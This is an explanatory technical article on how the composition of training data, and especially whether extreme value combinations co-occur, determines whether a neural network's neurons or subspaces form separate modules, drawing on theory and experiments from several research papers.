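# How training data composition affects whether a neural network's internal structure is modular

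## What a modular internal structure is, and how it is tested

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Its internal structure is modular to the extent that different parts handle different functions, so that removing one part disables one function and leaves the others working. Some trained networks are modular and others are not, which may be due to the network's design, the penalties applied during training, or the training data. The data could matter because a network may benefit from handling two quantities separately when they vary independently across the examples, and would benefit less when they always vary together.

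In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a network small enough to inspect in full. Its input is a picture of nine by nine pixels with one pixel lit, and it gives two outputs, what the picture contains and where. The picture is divided into nine blocks of three by three pixels. "Where" is the number of the block that holds the lit pixel, from one to nine. "What" is the pixel's place inside its block, also from one to nine, which stands in for the identity of an object.

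Between the 81 pixels and the two answers sit 25 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. The number that comes out for a given picture is the neuron's activation. With x for the pixels, h for the 25 activations, y for the two answers and φ for the activation function,

h = φ(W₁x + b₁),  y = W₂h + b₂

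and training consists in adjusting the roughly 2,100 numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ until the answers are right.

The source variables of this data, the underlying quantities that vary from picture to picture, are the object's identity and its position. A network that solves the task has to represent both, and a property of the input that a network represents is called a feature. The next step is to find where each feature lies in the 25 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 25-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Position might lie along a few of those axes, which means that only a few neurons carry it. It might instead lie along a slanted direction, such as one where neuron 3's activation rises while neuron 8's falls. A set of directions, slanted or not, spans a subspace.

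Dorrell and colleagues got two different structures from networks trained on the same pictures. When activations could not fall below zero and large weights and activations were penalized, the neurons split into one group that responded to "what" and another that responded to "where". Without those constraints, each neuron responded to both, a pattern neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Both kinds of network made almost no errors, so their internal structure can't be inferred from their answers on these pictures.

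### What can vary in the data

"Data composition" can refer to at least five properties: which combinations of values occur, how frequent each value is, how strongly the variables correlate, which tasks the network learns together, and in what order it learns them.

Nine objects and nine positions make 81 possible pictures, and an experimenter can leave some combinations out, for instance every picture that pairs a low-numbered object with a low-numbered position. Frequency is a separate property, since object 3 could appear in one picture out of a thousand and still appear equally often in all nine positions. Correlation is how well one variable predicts the other. Dorrell and colleagues raised it by duplicating pictures in which the object and position numbers match. All 81 combinations still occur, and no object or position becomes rarer than another, but a picture of object 3 is now more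 likely to show it in position 3.

Separating these properties takes some care, because deleting combinations also creates correlation. Dorrell and colleagues therefore compared deleting combinations with duplicating them at equal mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

The task mix is the set of answers a network is trained to give. The same 81 pictures could be used to teach "where" alone, both "what" and "where", or another function such as the sum of the two numbers. Order affects only when the network trains on each example. A network that trains on "what" first and "where" afterwards gets the same examples in total as one that alternates between them, but it may still end up with a different structure.

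### Neurons, rotated subspaces and linear subspaces

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that whether single neurons are specialised is a separate question from whether the computation is modular. Many researchers have treated mixed selectivity as the opposite of modularity, which the paper argues conflates the two. It defines three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before.

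The definition multiplies a layer's activations h by a square matrix T to get new coordinates z = Th. It then divides these coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. The levels differ in which matrices T they allow. At the level of neurons, T may only reorder the coordinates, so A and B must occupy disjoint sets of neurons. At the orthogonal level, T may rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles. At the linear level, T may be any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, stays under a chosen bound. A linear map can therefore separate directions that are not at right angles, and the bound limits how much it may distort the space.

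Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Let w stand for "what" and p for "where".

- If the activations are (w, p), the network is modular at the level of neurons.
- If they are (w + p, w − p), both neurons are mixed, but turning the axes by 45 degrees recovers w and p, up to scale and sign.
- If they are (w + p, p), no rotation works, because the direction along which w varies and the direction along which p varies lie 45 degrees apart and a rotation keeps them so. Subtracting the second activation from the first does work, and that is a linear map.

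An engineer could switch off "where" in the first of these networks by deleting a neuron, but would need to know T to do so in the other two.

### Clusters in the weight graph

Another line of work leaves activations aside and looks for modules in the weights. It treats the network as a graph in which neurons are nodes and the absolute size of each weight is the strength of a link. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division of the neurons into clusters X₁ to X_k by its normalised cut,

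n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over the neurons in the cluster, of the strength of all their links. A low value means a clean division. Filan and colleagues use a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, to look for a good division into twelve clusters. They then shuffle the weights within each layer, fifty times over for most networks, and score the shuffled copies in the same way. This yields two quantities: absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, and relative clusterability, which is how far the network beats its own shuffled copies. Trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones and often more clusterable than their shuffles. The effect is modest. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic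 in an absolute sense".

Network scientists more often use a measure called Q. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if one rewired the graph at random while keeping each node's number of links:

Q = (1/M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

M is the number of links, Aᵢⱼ marks whether neuron i links to neuron j, Pᵢⱼ is the chance of that link after random rewiring, and δ is 1 when the two neurons belong to the same group and 0 otherwise.

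A high Q does not guarantee that groups of neurons have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, joined two densely wired groups of 25 neurons by a fraction p of the possible links between them, so that Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), with a maximum of one half. Each group received its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so each group could recognise its own digit and pass a single bit across. Even with Q above 0.4, the groups specialised only weakly on three measures. This is less surprising given that a Q of 0.4 corresponds to a p of one ninth, or about 70 links in each direction, far more than a one-bit message needs.

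Weight clusters are thus best treated as candidate modules. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests them by disabling each cluster's neurons, or by generating images that excite them, and comparing the results with those for random groups of neurons. In the Berkeley thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, clustering found groups that mattered to performance and responded consistently to features of the input, but not every group it found did both.

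### Disentanglement, sparsity and superposition

Modularity is easy to confuse with disentanglement. In a disentangled representation, each dimension carries information about at most one underlying factor. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) defines a modular representation in almost exactly this way, and Dorrell and colleagues likewise call a representation modular when each neuron depends on at most one source variable. These definitions describe what a neuron responds to, but not what happens downstream when it goes silent. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the neurons of small networks by how they responded to inputs and, separately, by how they affected outputs, using Q to find the best grouping each time. Measures of the same type mostly agreed with one another, but input-based and output-based measures agreed little about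 which neurons belonged together.

Sparsity means that few neurons are active at once, or that few weights differ from zero. Sparsity and modularity can occur together, but they are different properties. The shuffled copies that Filan and colleagues use as a baseline are exactly as sparse as the original network. In small image-recognition networks, pruning most of the weights did not increase relative clusterability.

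In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features share space. Saha and colleagues point out that a feature spread over many neurons may still belong to a module. A rotation can spread two independent computations across every neuron in a layer while leaving their subspaces as separate as before.

### Removal as the test

A module is most usefully defined causally, as a part of a network (some neurons, a subspace or a set of weights) whose removal makes one function fail while leaving others intact. Researchers remove a part by ablation, which means setting its activations to zero or replacing them with an average or with values from another input.

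One such result is not enough. Suppose that silencing five neurons ruins "where" and spares "what". Perhaps "where" needs more precision, and damage anywhere would hit it first. Neuropsychologists, who face the same problem with brain injuries, look for a double dissociation: damage to part A harms only function A, and damage to part B harms only function B. A difference in difficulty cannot produce both halves of that pattern. Saha and colleagues turn it into a score, the double dissociation index:

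DDI = max( min(intended drops) − max(unintended drops), 0 )

An intended drop is the loss of accuracy on the function that a removal targets, and an unintended drop is the loss on the other function. For example, their networks for judging either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus were right 87% of the time on both when intact. Removing the motion subspace lowered motion accuracy to 51% and colour accuracy to 84%. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy to 56% and motion accuracy to 85%. The smaller intended drop is about 31 points and the larger unintended drop about 4, so the index is roughly 0.28.

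Selective responses are much easier to collect than ablation results, but they can overstate or understate modularity. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues fitted the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. Each explained about three quarters of the variance in its variable, and the two were almost at right angles, so motion and colour appeared to be clearly separated. Yet the network did not depend on either direction, since deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

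A test can also miss specialisation that exists. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and found that each neuron encoded exactly one object. Because of the correlations, an experimenter who knew of only two objects would have seen the third object's neurons respond to both, and would have wrongly concluded that those neurons encoded a mix of the two.

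Ablation can also give misleading evidence of modularity. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) randomly damaged a single pathway in a network that read words. Some lesions impaired abstract words and spared concrete ones, while others did the reverse. With enough random lesions, some will happen to impair one function and some the other. This objection is strongest when an investigator picks out two striking cases after the fact, and weaker when the investigator chooses the two parts beforehand, tests them on new trials and shows that damaging random parts does not have the same effects.

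### Recurrent networks that look mixed

Saha and colleagues ran that kind of test on recurrent networks, which process input step by step and carry their activations from one step to the next. Each network had 256 neurons and learned eleven short cognitive tasks from a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues on how one network handles many tasks. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive and has no upper limit, and others used tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Both types passed 95% accuracy on every task.

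The main comparison uses two tasks that share no computation. In Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues first measured selectivity, meaning how much each neuron's activation varied during one task relative to the other. By their criterion, 74% of neurons in the softplus network were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

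They then trained the matrix T together with two linear readouts, so that block A held enough information to produce the answers to Anti and block B enough for DM1. To test this, they ran the full network on 500 new trials per task, and at every time step set one block to zero and converted the result back into ordinary activations. The double dissociation scores were as follows.

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
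|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the apparently specialised neurons impaired other functions so much that the score fell to zero, and a learned search for a better assignment of neurons reached only 0.08. A rotation alone revealed a clear double dissociation in the same network. In the softplus column, the linear score is slightly lower than the rotation score, even though every rotation is also a permitted linear map and the best linear map therefore cannot be worse than the best rotation. The search for T can stop short of the best solution, so the scores are safest to read as lower limits.

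A flexible enough linear map could find two "modules" in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. When they paired DM1 with a version of itself that adds a delay, or with a version that adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to, no setting of the linear map scored above about 0.05. In ten motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26, while maps fitted to shuffled targets averaged 0.01. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned ones averaged 0.0009, which partly answers Plaut.

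Two further controls used an image-recognition model and tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. In the first, shuffling the content and style labels reduced separation to chance. The second tested functions that overlap by nature, using handwritten digits in 100 styles. The method separated content from style but did not separate an image's exact content from its digit category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

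Together, these controls make it hard to argue that the structure is an artifact of the matrix. However, when Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy on both judgements fell from 87% to about 72%, so both judgements also depend on dimensions outside the two modules. The contrast between softplus and tanh comes from a single pair of tasks out of the eleven.

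### Images and language

The abstract of the same paper extends the result to vision and language models, where content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation". However, Saha and colleagues removed (ablated) subspaces only in the recurrent networks. They tested the pretrained models by retrieval. For a given image, they found its nearest neighbours within the content subspace or the style subspace and counted how many shared its content or its style. In Swin-Base, an image model, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace after a linear map. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1, close to no separation, when neurons were only reordered. In the language model GPT-2 XL, grammar and meaning were likewise not separable by neurons, but a good deal separable by rotation. The ResNets,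 a family of image models, showed barely any separation at any level.

These findings show where information can be read, but readable information need not form a module. The motion and colour directions, for example, can be read, but the network does not use them. Saha and colleagues have yet to delete the content subspace and check whether the model stops recognising objects while still judging textures, which they list as a next step.

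Neuron ablations provide evidence of modularity in large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of the neurons in the models' feed-forward layers mattered most, then overwrote those neurons' activations with values from a near-identical problem that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Overwriting them lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks outside language. In the much smaller GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis of important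 neurons found only a broad split between language and everything else.

Han and colleagues' result is hard to compare with that of Saha and colleagues, who failed to separate anything by neurons in language models. Saha and colleagues tried to separate grammar from word meaning, whereas Han and colleagues count both as one domain, language, and expect them to share neurons. The two groups also looked at different neurons in different models, and one used ablation while the other used retrieval. Neither group varied the training data. Han and colleagues suggest that predicting text that calls for several kinds of reasoning at once pushes a model to keep them separate, but their experiments do not test this.

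### What "the data made it modular" can mean

In experiments that vary the training data, the conclusion can depend on how modularity is measured. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of small images placed side by side. In one dataset, both images always belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In another, the classes were random, and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers, which should favor processing the two halves separately. Networks trained on the second dataset were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. The relative difference is hard to attribute to one property of the data because the datasets differ in both the class combinations they contain and the task.

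In Béna and Goodman's networks, the two groups of neurons specialised less when the two digits in a pair matched more often. Q could not change because the experimenters had fixed the wiring between the groups in advance, so anyone who measured only Q would have concluded that the data made no difference. Similarly, a score computed on neurons in a tanh network could stay at zero while the subspaces separated or merged. Anyone who claims that a dataset made a network modular therefore needs to specify the measure and the level (neurons, rotated subspaces, linear subspaces or clusters of weights), since evidence at one level may not apply to the others.

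## Which combinations of variables must occur for neurons to separate them

Even under the constraints that split the what-where network's neurons into two groups (no negative activations, and a penalty on large weights and activations), whether neurons separate variables also depends on the data. Dorrell and colleagues worked out the exact conditions for simple networks. Separation depends mostly on whether the variables' extreme values occur together. Correlation matters less, and strongly correlated variables can still end up in separate neurons. "Separate" here refers to single neurons, not subspaces.

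### Independent variables get their own neurons

The theory began with variables that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, took k independent variables e, each with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. A layer of neurons represents them linearly, z = Me + b, and no activation may be negative. The layer's energy is the average of its summed squared activations. To stop the network from saving energy by falling silent, they fixed the total variance of the neurons at a constant C. The lowest energy for a given M is then

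E‖z‖² = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every permitted network. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two variables, so every network that minimizes the total represents the variables in separate neurons.

The reason is the bias, the constant each neuron adds to keep its activation from going negative. Suppose a neuron computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Because the variables are independent, e₁ will sometimes be −a while e₂ is a. The sum then drops to −1.4a, so the neuron needs a bias of 1.4a. Two separate neurons computing 0.8e₁ and −0.6e₂ need biases of 0.8a and 0.6a. Each bias is present on every input and adds its square to the energy, so the biases contribute 1.96a² for the mixed neuron and 1.00a² for the separate pair.

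Whittington and colleagues tested this in networks with one hidden layer, which received six independent variables in scrambled form and had to output six weighted sums of them. With nonnegative activations and penalties on both activity and weights, the hidden neurons specialised in single variables. When any one of these three constraints was removed, the neurons mixed variables.

Variables in real data are seldom independent, but the argument about the bias only requires that the two variables sometimes take their worst values at the same time.

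### What a mixed neuron costs

Dorrell and colleagues turned that observation into a condition that one can check on any finite dataset. Their model is a linear autoencoder, a network that converts its input into a layer of activations and rebuilds the input from them, using only weighted sums and constants. With s for the source variables and z for the activations, every example must satisfy

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

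and among all the networks that manage this, the theory looks for the one that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The angle brackets stand for an average over the dataset, ‖·‖² stands for a sum of squares, and λ sets how heavily weights are penalised relative to activity. These constraints closely resemble common practice in machine learning, where the ReLU activation function replaces negative values with zero and weight decay penalises large weights.

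For a given encoding strength of each variable, the weight penalty is lowest when different variables are encoded along orthogonal directions, which separate neurons already achieve. Mixing variables within neurons can therefore help only if it reduces neural activity.

Take two variables with mean zero and a neuron that computes w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The smallest bias that keeps it nonnegative is b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), where the minimum runs over the examples in the dataset. Its average squared activation is

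w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ + b²

Now split it into two neurons, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. Together they cost w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b₁² + b₂². The variance terms cancel, so the separate neurons are cheaper whenever

b² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > b₁² + b₂²

If both weights are positive and the two variables reach their lowest values in the same example, then b = b₁ + b₂, and b² exceeds b₁² + b₂² by 2b₁b₂. If they never reach their lowest values together, the mixed neuron can use a smaller bias and may incur a smaller penalty than two separate neurons.

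### The exact condition

The main theorem extends this comparison to any number of variables and every possible mixture of them. Let s̄ⱼ be variable j minus its mean, with its sign flipped if necessary so that its lowest value lies no further from zero than its highest. Provided the layer has more neurons than there are variables, the optimal autoencoder keeps them in separate neurons if and only if

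(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ wⱼ²(min s̄ⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables. If the inequality fails for some w, the network can add a faint neuron with those weights and weaken the separate neurons slightly to match. The activity cost falls, while the weight cost barely changes because it was already at its minimum. The price λ does not appear in the inequality at all.

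The condition can also be stated geometrically, using a matrix F with the square of each variable's lowest value, (min s̄ⱼ)², on its diagonal and the negative covariances −⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ everywhere else. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The convex hull of the data is, in two dimensions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. The variables get separate neurons if and only if the hull contains the ellipse. A follow-up paper, *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026), specifies that the hull and ellipse may touch only where the ellipse reaches furthest along one of the variables' axes.

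In the simplest case, a corollary shows that the optimal network separates the variables if their extreme values occur in every combination, so that the data reaches every corner of the box that encloses it. This property is called range independence. It doesn't depend on how often each corner occurs, so it is much weaker than statistical independence. Dorrell and colleagues also proved that range independence is enough when a variable has several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, and when the penalty on activity uses a power above one other than two. If the penalty is proportional to activity itself, mixed and separate codes can be equally good.

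The corollary's formula checks variables only in pairs, but with three variables, range independence has to hold for all of them jointly. Suppose three variables each take the values 1 and −1, and the third is always the product of the first two. Four equally frequent combinations remain: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two of the variables still take all four combinations of values and are statistically independent. But a neuron that adds up all three never falls below −1, so the left side of the theorem's inequality is 1 and the right side is 3. Three separate neurons use 6 units of energy, while four neurons that each respond to one combination carry the same information with the same weight penalty and use only 4 units.

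### Four corners and a diamond

Two small datasets show that correlation alone is a poor guide to whether neurons separate two variables. The first has four equally frequent points at the corners of a square, (s₁, s₂) = (±1, ±1). A neuron that computes s₁ + s₂ reaches −2 at the corner (−1, −1), so it needs a bias of 2, which gives a squared bias of 4. Separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, and their squared biases add up to 2. Because the variables are uncorrelated, no other term affects the comparison, and the neurons separate them.

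Now make the variables correlated by having them match in 95% of the examples, which gives a correlation of 0.9. All four corners still occur. The theorem's inequality reduces to

|w₁w₂| + 0.9w₁w₂ > 0

and this holds for any two nonzero weights. The closest contest comes from a neuron that computes the difference s₁ − s₂, because the difference rarely varies and so adds little variance. Even so, that neuron uses 4.2 units of energy and the separate pair uses 4. At a correlation of 0.99 the margin shrinks to 0.02, but it disappears only when the correlation is perfect, at which point two of the corners no longer exist.

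The second dataset has four equally frequent points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which form a diamond. As before, the correlation is zero and each variable ranges from −1 to 1. But whenever one variable is at an extreme, the other is at zero, so s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1. The mixed neuron needs a squared bias of 1, compared with a total of 2 for the separate pair, so mixing is favored.

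In the geometric version, the ellipse for both uncorrelated datasets is a circle of radius 1. This circle fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. Adding correlation to the first dataset stretches the circle into a slanted ellipse that still fits inside the square.

Dorrell and colleagues measure dependence as the mutual information between the variables, scaled to a maximum of 1. The variables are more dependent in the correlated corners (about 0.71) than in the diamond (about 0.67), yet they get separate neurons only in the correlated corners.

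Complete corners are sufficient for the variables to separate, but not necessary. If data is spread evenly over a square with the same triangle cut off each corner, the variables remain uncorrelated, so the ellipse is still the circle of radius 1. The theory predicts that the variables stay separate until the cuts reach that circle. This happens when the remaining shape is a regular octagon, with about 29% of each side removed at each end and about 17% of the square's area removed in total.

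### Tests on linear and nonlinear networks

Dorrell and colleagues first checked the theorem on the linear autoencoders it describes. They built two datasets that differ by a single point, chosen so that the hull encloses the ellipse only when the point is included. The optimal network had only separate neurons for the dataset with the point and some mixed neurons for the dataset without it. Across many other datasets, they measured the angle between the most mixed neuron's weights and the nearest variable's axis. The inequalities correctly predicted which datasets would give an angle of zero, and the size of the violation predicted well how mixed the neurons became. Statistical dependence between the variables did not predict the outcome.

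Nonlinear networks call for a different measure, because a neuron can respond to a variable in ways that a weight doesn't capture. The measure also has to allow for correlated variables, since a neuron that encodes only "what" will carry some information about "where" if the two are correlated. Let Cᵢⱼ be the information that neuron j carries about variable i when all the other variables are already known, as a share of the uncertainty that remains about variable i. For d variables, the score is

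CInfoM = (average over j of [maxᵢ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ] − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

It equals 1 if every neuron is informative about a single variable and 0 if every neuron is equally informative about all of them.

In the what-where task, Dorrell and colleagues compared three ways of making object and position depend on each other: deleting pictures from one corner of the nine-by-nine table of combinations, deleting them along the diagonals from the middle outwards, and duplicating pictures on a diagonal. At equal mutual information between the two variables, deleting the corner lowered the modularity score far more than the other two changes. Deleting the diagonals right out to the corner pictures did not force the neurons to mix object and position.

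Removing one picture from a corner did not cause mixing either, but removing more than one produced mixed neurons. The linear theory also predicts no mixing after a single deletion. With object and position numbered from one to nine, the hull's new edge lies about 5.0 units from the centre, and the ellipse reaches only about 4.0 in that direction. But by the same calculation, the ellipse still fits just inside the hull after a triangle of six pictures is removed, so a linear autoencoder should not mix the variables then either. The theory predicts which kind of deletion causes mixing in these nonlinear networks, but not exactly how many pictures must be removed.

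The same ranking appeared in two autoencoders. In both, removing corners mixed the variables much more than removing central data or adding correlations that left the corners in place. The first autoencoder had to reproduce three variables, each with 21 possible values, through a layer of six units. The second, a quantised latent autoencoder, worked on 12,288 images from Isaac3D, a dataset of realistic scenes, in which six properties varied. Each of its twelve internal units could take only ten values. It had strong weight decay but no explicit penalty on activity, and Dorrell and colleagues think the limited set of values plays a similar role to such a penalty.

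### Variables that change over time

In recurrent networks the variables can be signals, and the combinations that occur depend on how the signals vary over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks of 16 neurons to produce two cosine waves at once. If one wave has exactly twice the frequency of the other, the fast wave is at 1 whenever the slow one is at −1, so they never reach their lowest values together. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination. The theory predicts that neurons will mix the two waves in the first case and separate them in the second, and the trained networks, including nonlinear ones, matched this. Ratios such as 3:2 also gave separate neurons, although the proof for these covers only some cases.

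Grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at a regular lattice of positions as an animal moves around, provide a further test. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the lattice warped towards rewarded locations, so the cells encoded a mix of position and reward. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the lattice, but the cells still encoded only position. Reward and position were dependent in both experiments, since Butler and colleagues also rewarded some places more than others. This contradicts Whittington and colleagues' explanation that the results differed because reward and position were independent in one experiment but not the other. The remaining difference is that Butler and colleagues alternated the unevenly rewarded sessions with periods of randomly placed rewards, so every combination of reward and position could occur.

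Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this contrast in a linear recurrent network that moved through three-by-three rooms and reported both its position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They varied the share of rooms with fixed reward places and found that separate neurons encoded position and reward unless every room was of that kind. This supports the theory's emphasis on which combinations occur, although a simulation that matches two experiments can't establish why the animals' neurons behaved as they did.

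### Mixed neurons can still have separate subspaces

The prediction requires both constraints. Rotating the activations doesn't change the sum of their squares, and the weights can rotate with them without increasing the penalty. So without the nonnegativity constraint, nothing favors aligning the code with individual neurons, which is consistent with the mixed neurons in the unconstrained what-where networks. Penalties on quantities other than energy can also produce modular layers, as a noise-based penalty did in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025).

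Neurons that the theory counts as mixed may still be modular at the level of subspaces. For the diamond dataset, one optimal pair of neurons computes s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, up to scale and bias, and a rotation alone can undo this mixing. The missing corners therefore cause each neuron to mix the two variables, but the variables still occupy orthogonal subspaces.

### From the optimum to a trained network

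The theorem describes the best possible network, but training may not find it. *Convex Efficient Coding* partly addresses this problem. It represents a network by the similarity matrix Q, which holds the dot product of the activations for every pair of examples. When there are more neurons than examples, the optimisation problem is convex in Q, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes to Q is also the best overall. This also holds with fewer neurons if the optimal network uses few of them, as the modular one does. The result makes bad local solutions less of a concern, but training adjusts weights rather than Q, and the proof doesn't guarantee where a training run of limited length will end up.

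The original theorem also assumes that the variables are already separated in the input. In their 2026 paper, Dorrell and colleagues give the network only a linear mixture x = As, in which two variables may lie along directions that are not at right angles. The penalty on weights then pushes the codes for those two variables into alignment. Depending on its direction, this push can make a network mix variables that it would otherwise separate, or separate variables that it would otherwise mix, and simulations showed both effects. The ellipse now depends on A and λ as well as on the variables, so knowing which combinations occur is no longer enough to determine whether the network separates the variables.

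Nonlinear codes are a more serious problem. Whittington and colleagues later corrected one of their theorems, which covers networks that receive only a mixture of the variables, because its proof relied on an unstated assumption that the activations are linear in those variables. Their counterexample has two independent variables, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. All four are mixed, yet together they use 2/3 of a unit of energy, half of what the best linear code needs with equally large output weights. They use less because a neuron that carries only the positive half of a signal needs no bias. Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves into positive and negative parts also uses 2/3, so minimizing energy doesn't favor separate neurons over mixed ones in this example. The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues is unaffected,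 since it assumes a linear code from the start, but for nonlinear networks the support for range independence comes from experiments.

Whether neurons separate the variables also depends on their layer's depth. When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs to a network with five hidden layers, only the later layers separated the variables. They suggest that separation can begin only once a layer's activations are roughly linear in the variables.

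### Rare combinations

The theorem requires perfect reconstruction of every example, so a rare example constrains the solution as much as a common one. Ordinary training allows some error. If a combination makes up one example in ten thousand, only one ten-thousandth of its error counts toward the average loss, but the larger bias that a mixed neuron would need to accommodate it adds energy on every example, so a network may do better overall by getting the rare combination wrong.

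Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated this with the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of only 0.01. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network reproduced all four corners and kept the variables separate, but with a lighter error penalty it reproduced the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the variables. The 2026 paper derives a version of the condition for imperfect reconstruction, in which the strength of the penalties on activity and weights does matter. On a single dataset, neurons separated the variables when these penalties were weak and mixed them when the penalties were stronger.

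Frequency also had an effect in a recurrent network of 64 neurons that learned to imitate a smaller one, whose internal states served as the source variables. Removing the corner combinations of those states broke modularity quickly, and making them rarer broke it more slowly. Making the states more dependent on each other while preserving the corners left the neurons largely separate. For a network trained on ordinary data, an extreme combination therefore has to occur often enough for errors on it to add meaningfully to the training loss. Missing or very rare combinations can also let a network use one variable as a shortcut for another, which is a separate problem from whether neurons mix them.

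## Changing goals, several tasks and the reuse of features

The what-where networks were always trained to do the same job, and only the pictures varied. Training can also vary the job, by switching a network between goals or by teaching it several tasks together. Networks trained in these ways may develop separate parts, shared parts or both. A shared part is an example of feature reuse, in which one internal feature or component serves several tasks or domains. Reuse is different from modularity, but the two can occur together. For example, a group of neurons that stores an angle could serve ten memory tasks and still be a module if removing it ruined performance on those ten tasks but not on the others.

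### Goals that share subproblems

Living things have distinct organs, but computer simulations of evolution tend to produce non-modular designs. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that goals that change over time could explain the difference. If each new goal combines the same subproblems in a new way, a design with one part per subproblem can adapt by changing only how the parts are combined. Such goals are called modularly varying goals.

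Kashtan and Alon tested the idea on simulated populations of logic circuits, which mutated at random and left more copies if they computed the goal more accurately. Each circuit had four inputs, and the two goals were

G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Both goals, G₁ and G₂, require the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine the XOR outputs. Some populations evolved toward a fixed goal, and others toward a goal that switched between G₁ and G₂ every 20 generations.

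The score was Q, the measure of how far links fall inside groups, rescaled as

Q_m = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

where Q_rand is the average for comparable random networks and Q_max is the highest value that such a network could reach. Circuits scored 0.12 on average under the fixed goal and 0.54 under the alternating goals. Small neural networks, which had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel retina, scored 0.15 and 0.35.

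Kashtan and Alon used two controls to narrow down the cause. Switching between goals with no subproblems in common produced no modules, so changing goals was not enough by itself. Modules that had already evolved decayed once the goal stopped changing.

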